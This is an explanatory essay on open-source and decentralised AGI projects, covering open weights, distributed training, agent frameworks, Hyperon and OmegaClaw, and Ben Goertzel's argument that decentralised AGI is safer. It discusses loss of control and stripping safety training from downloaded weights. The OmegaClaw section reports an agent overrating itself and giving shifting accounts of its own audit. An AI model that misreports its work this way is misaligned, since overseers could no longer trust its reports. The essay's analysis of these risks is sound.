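# Open-source AGI projects, and whether distributed development is safer

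## What "open", "distributed" and "agent framework" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though builders define it differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with input from over 100 experts, defines it more strictly as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The best-known efforts to build AGI are at a few large companies that keep their models private, but many other groups are trying in the open. Some publish their models for anyone to download, some pool volunteers' computers over the internet, and some run blockchain networks that pay contributors in a tradable token. Others write the software that lets a model act on a computer by itself.

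Some of these groups think AGI is safer if many people build it, because no single company or state could then control the result. Their critics answer that nobody can monitor or recall a model once anyone can download it. Both could be right, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralised power among the benefits of downloadable models and misuse that nobody can monitor among their risks. Even Ben Goertzel, who argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* for the decentralised AGI design he has worked on for years, writes there that decentralisation rules out some pathologies but leaves room for others.

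Whether distributed development is safer depends a lot on what is distributed. It might be a finished model, the instructions for making one, the computers, or voting power.

### The parts that can be open

A language model begins with training data, mostly text. Training code runs that data through a large network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Using the model requires running the weights on a computer, and a company that does this for customers offers a running service. An agent framework is software around the model that lets it act in repeated steps. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, groups datasets, code and weights as the parts of the model and treats the wider system separately. A developer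 can publish any of these parts and keep the others private.

Outsiders can use Anthropic's Claude only as a service. They send requests and receive replies, and Anthropic can filter the requests, change the model or close an account. Closed models differ a little in how much access they allow. Bengio and colleagues' scale of access includes the image generator Midjourney v7, which people can use only through its own application, and GPT-5, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune (train further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

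DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, went further with its R1 model. It released the model as "open weights", meaning that anyone can download and run the weights, but the training data and training code stayed private. With the weights alone, people can use, alter and copy the model, but they can't check what it learned from or build it again. DeepSeek or anyone else can also offer such a model as a service with filters and logs, but those cover only that service's traffic.

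Most models called "open source" are really open-weight, as Bengio and colleagues point out. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of how much developers disclose about training, covered 41 base-model releases from 17 model families. It classed 27 as open weights and 14 as open source or reproducible. The auditors chose which releases to include, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to the field.

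A project can also do the reverse and publish the training recipe without the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with public code and training recipes for all its reported models, but with weights for only 16 of them, which use the standard Transformer design. The weights from 48 runs of a different design are private, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again. That is a nuisance with small research models, but developing a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a published recipe for one would mostly help organisations that could already afford to use it.

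A fully open model is one whose weights, training code and training data are all public. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one from a Swiss project. Its weights and code are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and every dataset is public, although outsiders must fetch some of the data from the original providers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another, a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers released the weights from the end of each major training stage. Researchers can use these to look for the stage at which a behaviour first appeared, which they could not do with the final weights alone.

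People disagree about how much of this counts as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, has written one for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers must publish the weights and the complete code, but they can describe the training data instead of publishing it if the description is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. For example, a developer could keep hospital records private if it described them properly. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this rule remains contested, and reserves the label "fully open source" for systems released with all their training data. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, also counts a model as truly open source only if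 its data and code are public.

The BigScience project published the weights, data and code of its BLOOM model, but under licences that still restricted what people may do with them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are "partially open" in one of these schemes and open-weight in another, so it is more reliable to ask about each part of a model separately than to rely on a label.

For misuse, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them can run the model out of the developer's sight and retrain it to weaken its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm). R1 and Apertus are similar in this respect. Published data and code matter more for scrutiny, because they let outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does.

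### Where the work happens and who decides

"Distributed" means that work or machines are spread over many places, while "decentralised" means that no single party can decide for the whole. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished between them in a 2017 essay republished by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). He separated the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that control them. He called such properties "quite independent of each other", though he granted that in some cases it is hard to picture one without the other.

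OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, so the work was distributed, but control was centralised in OpenAI. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is close to the opposite case. Its main accelerator is at one site near Geneva, and its member states govern it through a council in which each has a vote.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, apply the distinction to the training of AI models. What they call distributed training has one central organiser using computers in distant places. "Multi-site training" is a clearer name for it, since "distributed" gets used for nearly everything. In decentralised training, independent parties pool their computers over the internet to train one model. Sorting cases by the number of contributors and the number of locations gives four boxes, one of them empty:

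| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party supplies the computers | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties supply the computers | No example yet | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

Both kinds of spread-out training benefit from newer methods that let separate copies of a model exchange updates only rarely, so slower connections will do. Large companies train at several sites because it is hard to find enough power in one place. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, a level that would supply about 80,000 households. They expect multi-site training to help the leading companies keep growing and so reinforce their lead. By contrast, the start-ups behind decentralised training want to counterbalance those companies with models that the contributors own together.

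INTELLECT-1's classification needs a caveat. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as having no central coordinator, but acknowledge that no training protocol had fully achieved this by mid-2025. In most networks, either every update passed through one server, or one organisation assigned the tasks and monitored the machines. A project can therefore use strangers' computers on several continents while a single company chooses the data and decides when to stop. The phrase "decentralised training" is good evidence about who owns the machines, but who controls the project has to be checked separately.

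An open model can still be developed by a single company. DeepSeek alone decided what went into R1. Publishing the weights let others use the model but gave them no say in how DeepSeek makes the next one. Outsiders can fork R1, meaning they can run and change their own copies, and DeepSeek has no authority over those forks.

Goertzel relies heavily on this difference. He accepts that anyone can download open weights, remove the safety training and run the result alone. He aims to design his own network so that much of its intelligence is spread across the whole, and he hopes a copy run separately would therefore lose most of its advantage. He concedes that a determined state might still rebuild enough of the network elsewhere.

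### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it needs another program to open a file or send an email for it. That program is the agent framework, which supplies the tools, keeps the memory and applies the permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software, but the same steps would work for a household errand. Suppose someone types, "Find out when my library book is due and put a reminder in my calendar."

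1. The framework puts this goal into a prompt, along with a list of available tools (a mail search and a calendar), the permission rules and any saved notes it has about the user.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model's output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies a mail search for "library due date".
3. The framework runs the search. The model itself never touches the mailbox.
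4. The search returns an email with a due date of the 16th. The framework adds this result to the earlier text, which now serves as the working memory of the task, and sends the whole lot back to the model.
5. The next output is another tool call, for a calendar entry on the 15th. If the rules require consent, the framework waits for the user to approve. Then it creates the entry and adds the confirmation to the text.
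6. The model runs a third time. Its output contains no tool call, just a sentence saying that the reminder is in place, so the loop ends and the user gets control back.

In Codex, the model keeps nothing between calls, so the framework must resend the conversation each time. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation passes a set length, the framework replaces it with a shorter version, and details left out may no longer affect what happens next.

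The library errand takes three model calls. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and few users will read hundreds of steps. Users therefore rely heavily on the permissions, which can cover less than they appear to. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, but it applies only to the built-in command tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

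The framework and the model are separate, so one can be open while the other is closed. Codex CLI's code is public, but it usually runs OpenAI's closed models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that it can also use other models through a compatible interface. The choice of model matters a good deal for oversight, because every pass through the loop with a closed model goes through the provider, who can refuse a request or cut the user off, whereas the whole loop can run without an outside company if the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

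### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

People who argue about whether open AGI is "safe" often have different harms in mind, which the library agent can illustrate on a small scale. One is misuse, where the system does what a malicious user intends, as when a thief has the agent search a stolen mailbox for passwords. Another is loss of control, where the agent carries on after its owner has tried to stop it and nobody can find a way to make it stop. Bengio and colleagues define the serious version as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A third is concentration of power, where one company runs the agents that everybody depends on and can read, steer or withdraw them as it likes, even if every agent does exactly what the company tells it to.

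Reducing one harm can increase another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors describe as rough, considers what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI efforts. Western companies would have less reason to race each other and skimp on safety. The weights might be harder to steal, which would keep dangerous abilities away from more people, although a single project would also attract more serious attacks. But fewer independent experts would be able to notice, for instance, that somebody had built secret loyalties into a system, and a small group would find it easier to seize power permanently. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses its uncertainty.

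That comparison is between one project and several, so we can't learn much from it about publishing the weights. Five companies that guard their models would check each other's power to some degree without letting anyone download them. An open release reaches far more people, including those who want to misuse the model, so evidence for having several projects doesn't automatically support giving everyone the weights.

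If a model ran on a network of equals with no central point of control, no company or government could seize it by taking over one office, but there would also be no obvious place to intervene if the model started doing damage. Kryś and colleagues report that people working on decentralised AI know this as the "no off-switch" problem and had no clear solution as of mid-2025.

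## The open projects that aim at general intelligence

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, has twice tried to count the world's AGI projects. Seth Baum ran the first survey in 2017, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated it with better search methods in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They searched journals, conference papers, the code-sharing site GitHub and the company database Crunchbase for anyone who claimed to be building AGI or was building something that would count as it. For each project they recorded its country, institution, size, goals and attitude to safety, and whether outsiders could download its code.

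The first survey found 45 active projects in 2017 and the second found 72 in 2020, but most of the increase came from a more thorough search. When Fitzgerald and colleagues went back over 2017 with the new methods, they found 70 projects that had been active then. By the corrected count, the share of projects that published code was 46% in both years (32 of 70 in 2017 and 33 of 72 in 2020). The original 2017 list put it at 56% (25 of 45), so comparing the two surveys directly wrongly suggests that openness declined. Of the other projects in 2020, five gave out code on request and 34 offered none.

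These counts use broad definitions. A project counted as active if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years, even a website update, and as open if it had published any of its AGI code. Most projects were small or medium-sized, and most did no visible work on safety.

The survey covers the older AGI community well but misses much of the present field, mainly because it left out deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless the developers explicitly said they were pursuing AGI. That was sensible in 2020, because there were too many deep learning projects to review individually. OpenAI and DeepMind qualified because they had stated that aim. Deep learning has since produced the language models that most open projects now depend on. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral didn't exist yet, and the survey had no category for published weights.

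### Hyperon

Much of that older community works on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind made of cooperating parts such as memory, reasoning and attention. The survey lists Soar, from the University of Michigan, and ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon. OpenCog is more relevant here because Ben Goertzel's decentralised design grew out of it.

In the late 1990s, Goertzel's group tried to run cooperating programs across the internet. The group then built a more conventional system called Novamente, and in 2008 published much of its code as OpenCog. OpenCog was slow and hard to use, so around 2020 some of its developers began an almost complete rewrite called Hyperon. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) set out the design in *OpenCog Hyperon*. They want AGI "at the human level and beyond" and don't think a system centred on a language model can achieve that.

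Hyperon's main store, the AtomSpace, is a graph of explicit entries called atoms, which a person can read directly, unlike a language model's weights. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two nodes, as "owns" might join "Maya" and "car". An AtomSpace link can join any number of nodes and other links, so the AtomSpace can store "Tom doubts that Maya owns a car" as a link from Tom to the whole statement about Maya. The developers call this structure a metagraph and use it for facts, plans and programs.

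They also wrote a programming language, MeTTa, for searching and rewriting the AtomSpace. A tiny program might look like this:

```
(Maya owns a car)
(Tom owns a bicycle)
! (match &self ($who owns a car) (ask $who for a lift))
```

The first two lines go into the AtomSpace as facts. The exclamation mark means "run this now", `&self` means the AtomSpace that contains the program, and `$who` is a blank to fill. The interpreter searches for an entry that fits the pattern, finds Maya, and returns `(ask Maya for a lift)`. If the same blank appears twice, it has to stand for the same thing both times.

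MeTTa differs from an ordinary database query language in that its programs are themselves made of atoms, so one program can find and rewrite another, or rewrite itself. Alexey Potapov, one of the language's designers, argues that reasoning rules written in an ordinary language such as Python would be inaccessible to the system. Being able to rewrite its own code is useful for a system meant to improve itself, but it also makes safety testing harder, because a check on the current code may not hold after the system changes it.

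Several algorithms share the AtomSpace. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw uncertain conclusions from uncertain beliefs. Its basic chain of reasoning, from A to B to C, uses ordinary probability:

P(C given A) = P(C given B) × P(B given A) + P(C given not-B) × P(not-B given A)

Suppose 80% of messages from new accounts come from bots, 90% of bot messages are spam, and 10% of other messages are spam. The chance that a message from a new account is spam is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. This assumes that bots on new accounts send spam at the same rate as bots in general. If they don't, the answer is wrong. PLN therefore also tracks how much evidence supports each belief. Its beliefs don't all have to agree. Goertzel explains that it can assemble a consistent picture of one part of the world when a task requires it.

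Evolutionary program search scores short candidate programs on a task, keeps the best, makes altered and recombined copies, and repeats. Hyperon adds the winning program to the AtomSpace. Another algorithm gives each atom an importance value that spreads along its links, and the atoms above a threshold serve as working memory. Language models are another component, which *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes as useful mainly for recognising and recombining surface patterns.

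Most of these methods are old, and none has produced AGI alone. Goertzel and colleagues hope to reach it through what they call cognitive synergy, in which one method helps when another gets stuck. For example, if PLN has too little information about bots to reach a conclusion, evolutionary search could look for a pattern in the stored messages and return the result to PLN. The 2023 paper charts in detail which process should help which, but these are hypotheses about the design, not measurements.

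OpenNARS, a smaller open project, implements the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Pei Wang of Temple University designed NARS for situations where knowledge and computing time are always insufficient. It gives each belief a frequency (the share of evidence in favour) and a confidence, usually n / (n + 1) for n pieces of evidence. If three out of four observed swans are white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If 30 out of 40 are white, the frequency is the same but the confidence rises to about 0.98. *About MeTTa NARS* describes Hyperon's own version, which is meant for reasoning in real time from an agent's experience.

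### OmegaClaw and the missing tests

OmegaClaw, an agent framework, is the part of Hyperon that ordinary people can talk to. Its general design comes from OpenClaw, a personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built in November 2025 to organise his digital life, according to AFP's *OpenAI hires creator of 'OpenClaw' AI agent tool* (2026).

Fetch.ai, a company allied with Goertzel's SingularityNET, describes how OmegaClaw works in a guide titled *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. The control loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa. The agent has a working memory, a long-term memory and the AtomSpace. On each pass, the language model chooses a skill such as web search, or sends a question to PLN or the NARS logic. By default, the agent runs for up to 50 turns after a message, goes idle, and wakes for another turn every ten minutes. Users can also choose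 a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel says that OmegaClaw is not human-level AGI and describes its Hyperon layer as thin. His main evidence that it is interesting is a conversation with the first OmegaClaw agent. He gave the agent a mathematical paper on honesty he had written with several language models. The agent objected that a penalty for dishonesty can't correct false beliefs that the system has no way to detect, and cited an earlier audit in which it had overrated itself. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper. Days later, the agent reported that it had written code for regular checks of this kind.

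The objection is a good one, but the conversation is weak evidence for Hyperon. The agent's account of the audit changed from one message to a later one: it first said that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, then said two out of seven. Goertzel says in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but the agent reported that the new checks were not running in its main loop. Most importantly, he didn't give the same paper to the same language model without the Hyperon parts. Language models can criticise mathematical papers without an AtomSpace, so it is impossible to tell what Hyperon added.

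In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel admits that his team doesn't yet have a set of tasks for measuring progress. He wrote it the week after AGI-26, the AGI community's annual conference (scheduled for 27–30 July, according to the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference*, 2026). He proposes to measure what a group of OmegaClaw agents can do, add one mechanism, measure again under matched conditions, and keep or reject the mechanism. The planned tests include mazes, a simulated robot garden and mathematical proofs. He would use narrow programs trained for each test to check whether it is too easy, and some deliberately bad agents to check whether the scoring catches them.

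One part of the plan could test cognitive synergy directly, although the developers would be evaluating their own system. The team would run the agents with neither of two mechanisms, with each alone, and with both. If the agents solved 40 problems out of 100 with neither, 45 with either one, and 65 with both, then 15 of the solved problems would come from the combination, because adding the two separate gains of five would bring the total only to 50.

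No independent capability results for Hyperon or OmegaClaw have turned up. *ClawArena* (2026) compares five agent frameworks, including MetaClaw, which saves lessons from its failures and adds them to later prompts. MetaClaw is a different system from OmegaClaw, although Goertzel mentions in *DeAI After Mythos* that OmegaClaw used to be called MeTTaClaw.

Outsiders have tested GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from OpenAI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. One is ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. The ARC Prize organisation measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard software, and at 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. When announcing AGI-26 in May,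 Goertzel had said that serious researchers understand that "scaling LLMs will not get us to full human-level AGI". He may still be right, since one benchmark can't settle the question. But on present evidence, a language model has shown some ability to learn in unfamiliar settings in outside tests, which Hyperon has not done.

### Token networks

SingularityNET, which Goertzel also leads, is building the network he wants Hyperon to run on. It began in 2017 as a marketplace where developers sell AI services over a blockchain. In 2024 it joined Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which set out to merge their tokens, though Ocean later left.

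The alliance's main technical project is ASI:Chain, a blockchain meant to run AI programs on machines around the world. Robotics and Automation News reported that the SingularityNET Foundation and its partners presented a test network for developers and the first alpha version of the Hyperon framework at the Web Summit in Lisbon. The ASI Alliance announced that "no single company holds the keys" to these tools. But in June 2026 Goertzel was still describing ASI:Chain as coming "soon", so the decentralised AGI he defends is mostly a plan. He also expects Hyperon not to need giant data centres, partly because the neural methods that suit it can adjust each connection using nearby information. That too will be hard to judge until there is a capable system to run.

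Bittensor is best understood as a market for AI components rather than a single design for a mind. It is a blockchain with many "subnets", each a continuing competition in some task, such as answering questions or training a model. Participants called miners do the work, others called validators score it, and the network pays both in its own token, TAO. Contributors on one subnet trained a language model called Covenant-72B. The payments can attract a lot of computing power without any agreement on what intelligence is, but miners earn more by raising their scores, which may not be the same as doing useful work.

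### Shared training and open research models

Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, says it wants to build open superintelligence. Investors fund the company, which publishes its model weights and training software. People often call training runs like INTELLECT-1's "volunteer training", though the participants can be companies or people hoping for a reward.

Nous Research, another start-up, works on a network for shared training and publishes its own Hermes models, many of which are built on other companies' open weights. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. Groups that want independence from large developers therefore still rely on some of them for initial training, the most expensive step.

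Pluralis is only partly open. It splits a model among the participants' computers so that nobody holds all the weights. Contributors are supposed to share in the ownership and income. If this works, anyone could help train the model but nobody could download it, which would avoid some of the dangers of open weights and lose some of the benefits.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes OLMo, a family of fully open language models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and later became a non-profit. It published the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Pythia, a family of models saved at many points during training. Neither organisation presents these models as an attempt to build AGI. Both supply materials for scientific research that other projects can build on.

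### Open-weight companies and agent frameworks

The strongest downloadable models, which trail the best closed models, come from companies, several of them Chinese. DeepSeek, which grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer, says it is pursuing AGI, as do Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, publishes the MiMo models. The French company Mistral publishes some models and sells others, mostly to businesses. Each company decides for itself what to train and release, as DeepSeek did with R1.

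AutoGPT made agent frameworks popular in 2023, and OpenClaw brought them to far more people in early 2026. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs OpenClaw with Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on the user's own computer.

OpenClaw's main rival is Hermes Agent, from Nous Research. A user can give Hermes Agent a lasting goal, and after each response a second model judges whether the agent has finished, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. If it hasn't, the agent continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit on turns. OpenClaw offers something similar through an add-on. Both frameworks let users apply any improvement in the underlying models to long tasks almost at once. For that reason, they may matter more for AGI than the projects with AGI in their names, even though neither framework contains a theory of general intelligence.

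| Project | Stated aim | What is open | Who pays | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperon and OmegaClaw | AGI at human level and beyond | Code | SingularityNET and partners | Early software; no independent capability results |
| OpenNARS | General reasoning with limited knowledge | Code | Mainly academic research | Research software; OmegaClaw uses NARS logic |
| SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance | Decentralised AGI and superintelligence | Much of the platform code | Token sales and investors | ASI:Chain still "soon" in June |
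| Bittensor | A market for machine intelligence | Network code; subnets vary | Newly issued TAO tokens | Running network; supplies parts |
| Prime Intellect | Open superintelligence | Weights and training software | Investors and customers | Several models released |
| Nous Research | Open models and agents | Weights and agent code | Investors | Hermes Agent competes with OpenClaw |
| Pluralis | Models that contributors own together | Participation, but not full weights | Investors | Experimental |
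| OLMo (Ai2) | Scientific study of language models | Weights, code and data | Donations and grants | Research models; supplies parts |
| EleutherAI | Open AI research | Weights, code and data | Donations and grants | Research group; supplies parts |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | AGI | Weights of main models | Investors and customers | Among the leading open-weight developers |
| Xiaomi and Mistral | Models for products and businesses | Weights of some models | Sales and investors | Commercial developers; supply parts |
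| OpenClaw | A personal agent | Code | Its creator at first | Popular; OpenAI hired its creator in February |

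## The case that open, decentralised AGI is safer

Ben Goertzel made one of the most detailed arguments for decentralised AGI in a June 2026 essay. He was replying to ideas that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

As Goertzel describes it, Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development. Laboratories in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had. OpenAI wants the United States to stay in the lead and AI to help defenders more than attackers. Goertzel replies that nobody can enforce a pause unless powerful AI needs huge data centres that inspectors can find. He doesn't trust OpenAI's plan either, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behaviour, and because the customer,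 which might be an army, decides how to use it.

He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI each rely too much on one variable, speed for Anthropic and who leads for OpenAI. He tries not to do the same with decentralisation. He thinks whether it makes AGI safer depends on seven other conditions, and that Hyperon running on ASI:Chain would meet them better than the alternatives.

### What Goertzel wants to avoid

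People use "alignment" to mean either that an AI wants what humans want or that it never does anything terrible to humans, whatever it wants. Goertzel calls the second "acatastrophe" and thinks it is enough for survival. An AGI could find human art worthless and spend its time on mathematics that nobody can follow, and it would still meet this standard if it never killed, enslaved or tormented people or ruined their lives. Sharing human values wouldn't guarantee that an AGI met the standard, since most of the people who have caused mass destruction had recognisably human values.

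Dan Faggella, a friend of Goertzel's, argues instead that the best outcome is a "worthy successor", an intelligence so valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in their place. Goertzel has some sympathy with this view, but he considers any forced replacement of humanity a catastrophe, however impressive the replacement.

Goertzel doesn't think a catastrophe is especially likely, but he doesn't rely on a superintelligence being kind. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said he had tried to convince himself that it would probably become compassionate even after a nasty start, but hadn't quite managed to. So he wants a design that would help people notice and correct a bad superintelligence.

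The lower target is sensible, because engineers don't have to settle what all human values are before they start. But it is still hard to meet if there are many AGIs, since each one has to stay harmless or the others have to stop it. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody intervened, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Goertzel's strong concern about people running their own copies is therefore understandable.

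### The seven conditions

Goertzel calls the conditions "hinges". The first, the chokepoint, is whether AGI will need a giant, expensive supercomputer. If it does, governments can find the machine and limit what its owners do. If AGI can run on ordinary computers, governments can't do this, and AGI will spread whether or not anyone wants it to. Goertzel is building Hyperon for the second case. He expects it to run on ordinary computers in many places, with SingularityNET and ASI:Chain coordinating them.

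Observability is whether people can tell what a system is doing, including whether it has quietly rewritten its own code. Goertzel points out that researchers mostly have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour. With Hyperon, they could query the AtomSpace (its store of explicit facts and programs), read a chain of PLN reasoning, or look at the candidate programs that its evolutionary search produces. Outsiders could also make these checks, which they couldn't do if the system were kept inside a closed laboratory.

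Goertzel uses "takeoff" to mean how suddenly AI's abilities grow once it starts improving itself. Being first brings money and status if growth is gradual, but might bring control of the future if it is sudden. He doesn't claim to know which it will be, but he thinks Hyperon would improve through small, readable changes, such as a revised belief or a newly tested program, so people could follow what was happening.

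Goertzel regards forkability, meaning whether a group can copy an AGI and run it alone, as the crux. If copies work well alone, the main danger comes from the worst group that has one. Otherwise, the danger depends more on who governs the shared system. Anyone could copy Hyperon's code, but Goertzel thinks the copy would be much less capable without the live network's constantly updated model of the world, its marketplace of other agents, and the reputations that participants had built up.

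Lead-scaling refers to whether the shared network's lead over copies of it keeps growing. Goertzel expects it to grow because more participants would give the network a richer picture of the world and make it improve faster. A copy taken in March would then be further behind in June than it was in April. A closed laboratory's lead depends on secrecy, so the laboratory can lose it if a spy steals its work.

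The offence-defence condition concerns whether an early advantage in AI is more useful for attacking or for defending. The answer depends on how quickly the harm arrives, whether anyone can trace it and whether there is a remedy. Nobody can recall a released virus the way a company can repair a hacked computer. Goertzel compares a network with thousands of independent watchers to an immune system, though he accepts that no design makes the worst biological cases easy to handle.

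Finally, stewardship concerns whether the people in charge want what is good for everyone and are competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel thinks that a company ultimately works for its shareholders and a state for its own dominance, while a network would pursue a blend of its participants' aims. He doesn't trust voting by token holdings to produce a good blend, because rich holders ("whales") can take over. He wants reputation to count as well, and a constitution to limit what even a majority can do.

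### The argument and its concessions

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AGI will be able to run on ordinary computers, so nobody will be able to confine it to a few places.
2. The useful question is therefore which kind of widely spread AGI is least dangerous.
3. It is less dangerous if people can see what it is doing, if nobody can carry off a copy that works well alone, and if the shared version stays ahead of anyone who tries.
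4. It is also less dangerous if it answers to many people and not to one company or state.
5. Hyperon on ASI:Chain could have all these properties. Closed laboratories and freely downloadable black-box models each lack several of them.
6. So Hyperon on ASI:Chain is the best available bet for avoiding catastrophe.

In the fifth step, Goertzel rejects ordinary open-weight releases as firmly as he rejects closed laboratories. He objects to the laboratories because outsiders can't see inside them and one organisation could use AGI to dominate everyone else. He objects to what he calls an uncoordinated swarm of black-box weights because nobody can see inside those models either, and anyone can use a copy for harmful purposes. His essay therefore gives little support to releases like DeepSeek's R1.

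Goertzel concedes three weaknesses. First, an attacker may need an advantage in only one field, while defenders have to be ready in all of them. He suggests that a group with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the shared network might still be able to make a bioweapon and hide in a bunker for a month. Second, a state could rebuild enough of the network for itself. Third, nobody has solved the problem of powerful participants capturing the network's government, and he calls a fair constitution "a design goal, not a guarantee".

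The bioweapon example is the strongest objection, because staying ahead doesn't help with it. If a system becomes dangerous at a capability of 10, a stolen copy at 10 is dangerous even when the network is at 100. If the network then grows to 1,000 and thieves can still steal a copy a tenth as capable, that copy will be at 100. The network's lead will have grown from 90 to 900, but the stolen copy will also be more dangerous.

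Goertzel seems to recognise this. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* goes further and requires that the most capable system an attacker could extract with a given budget and time must not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe alone. He hopes to achieve this by splitting a key part of Hyperon among many machines. His other reply is that spies and imitators could defeat a closed laboratory's secrecy too. That is a fair criticism of the laboratories, but it still leaves everyone exposed to the bioweapon.

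### Whether people could understand Hyperon

Hyperon's explicit logic has an advantage over a language model because people can inspect and correct it more directly than they can billions of weights. If PLN wrongly concluded that an account belonged to a bot, someone could read the beliefs behind the conclusion, see how much evidence supported each one and correct the mistake.

Still, a person can read every step of the reasoning without understanding the system, because the steps may not reveal what was left out. Suppose a hospital asks Hyperon for the cheapest way to reduce infections, and it recommends closing a ward. A doctor might check 40 steps and find them all correct, yet fail to notice that none of them accounts for where the ward's patients would go.

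Goertzel calls this choice "inference control" and considers it the hardest part of making logic-based AI work at scale. Programmers can't just write a rule for it, so Hyperon would have to reason slowly and badly at first, find patterns in what worked, use them to guide its next attempts, and repeat. He describes this learning as "inevitably a complex, chaotic process". The readable logic would therefore depend on learned patterns that could be much harder to read.

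His method of preventing theft would make those habits even harder to inspect. In Part 2, he proposes splitting the most valuable part of the inference controller into secret shares. A group of machines would jointly calculate the next step without assembling the whole controller in readable form. This would prevent thieves from copying it, but it would also prevent inspectors from reading it directly. Goertzel does include audit records, proofs that disclose selected facts, and human review for the most dangerous tasks. These would help inspectors, but they offer much less than the public, inspectable thinking he promises in Part 1.

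In the current software, a language model also strongly influences the readable parts. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the model orchestrates the two logic engines, so an opaque component helps decide which questions they get. Goertzel says his team is gradually moving control into the AtomSpace, but even the finished design would include neural networks.

Another difficulty comes up in Goertzel's conversation with the first OmegaClaw agent. The agent said that its self-audit caught none of its inflated beliefs about itself, and that only a colleague's challenge exposed any of them. Recording the beliefs explicitly didn't make them true, and the agent couldn't see the contradictions between parts of its memory.

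Goertzel's revised mathematics makes the same point. He derives an upper limit on an agent's total dishonesty, in the form of a fraction with this denominator:

λθ − B

Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden contradictions that audits expose, and B is a constant for the cost of honest repairs. The limit is meaningful only when λθ is larger than B. If B is 2 and λ is 10, audits have to expose more than a fifth of the hidden contradictions. If they expose none, λθ is zero however large the penalty is. Goertzel therefore wants regular audits that run whether or not the agent suspects a problem. Publishing a system's beliefs would similarly help only if a person or another program compared them.

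Much of this does not depend on decentralisation. Readable reasoning is mainly a reason to prefer Hyperon's type of design, which a closed company could also run in private. A decentralised network could still run an opaque language model. Openness lets more people read the system's reasoning, and the agent's failed self-audit suggests that outside readers are worth having.

### A gradual takeoff, and a working Hyperon

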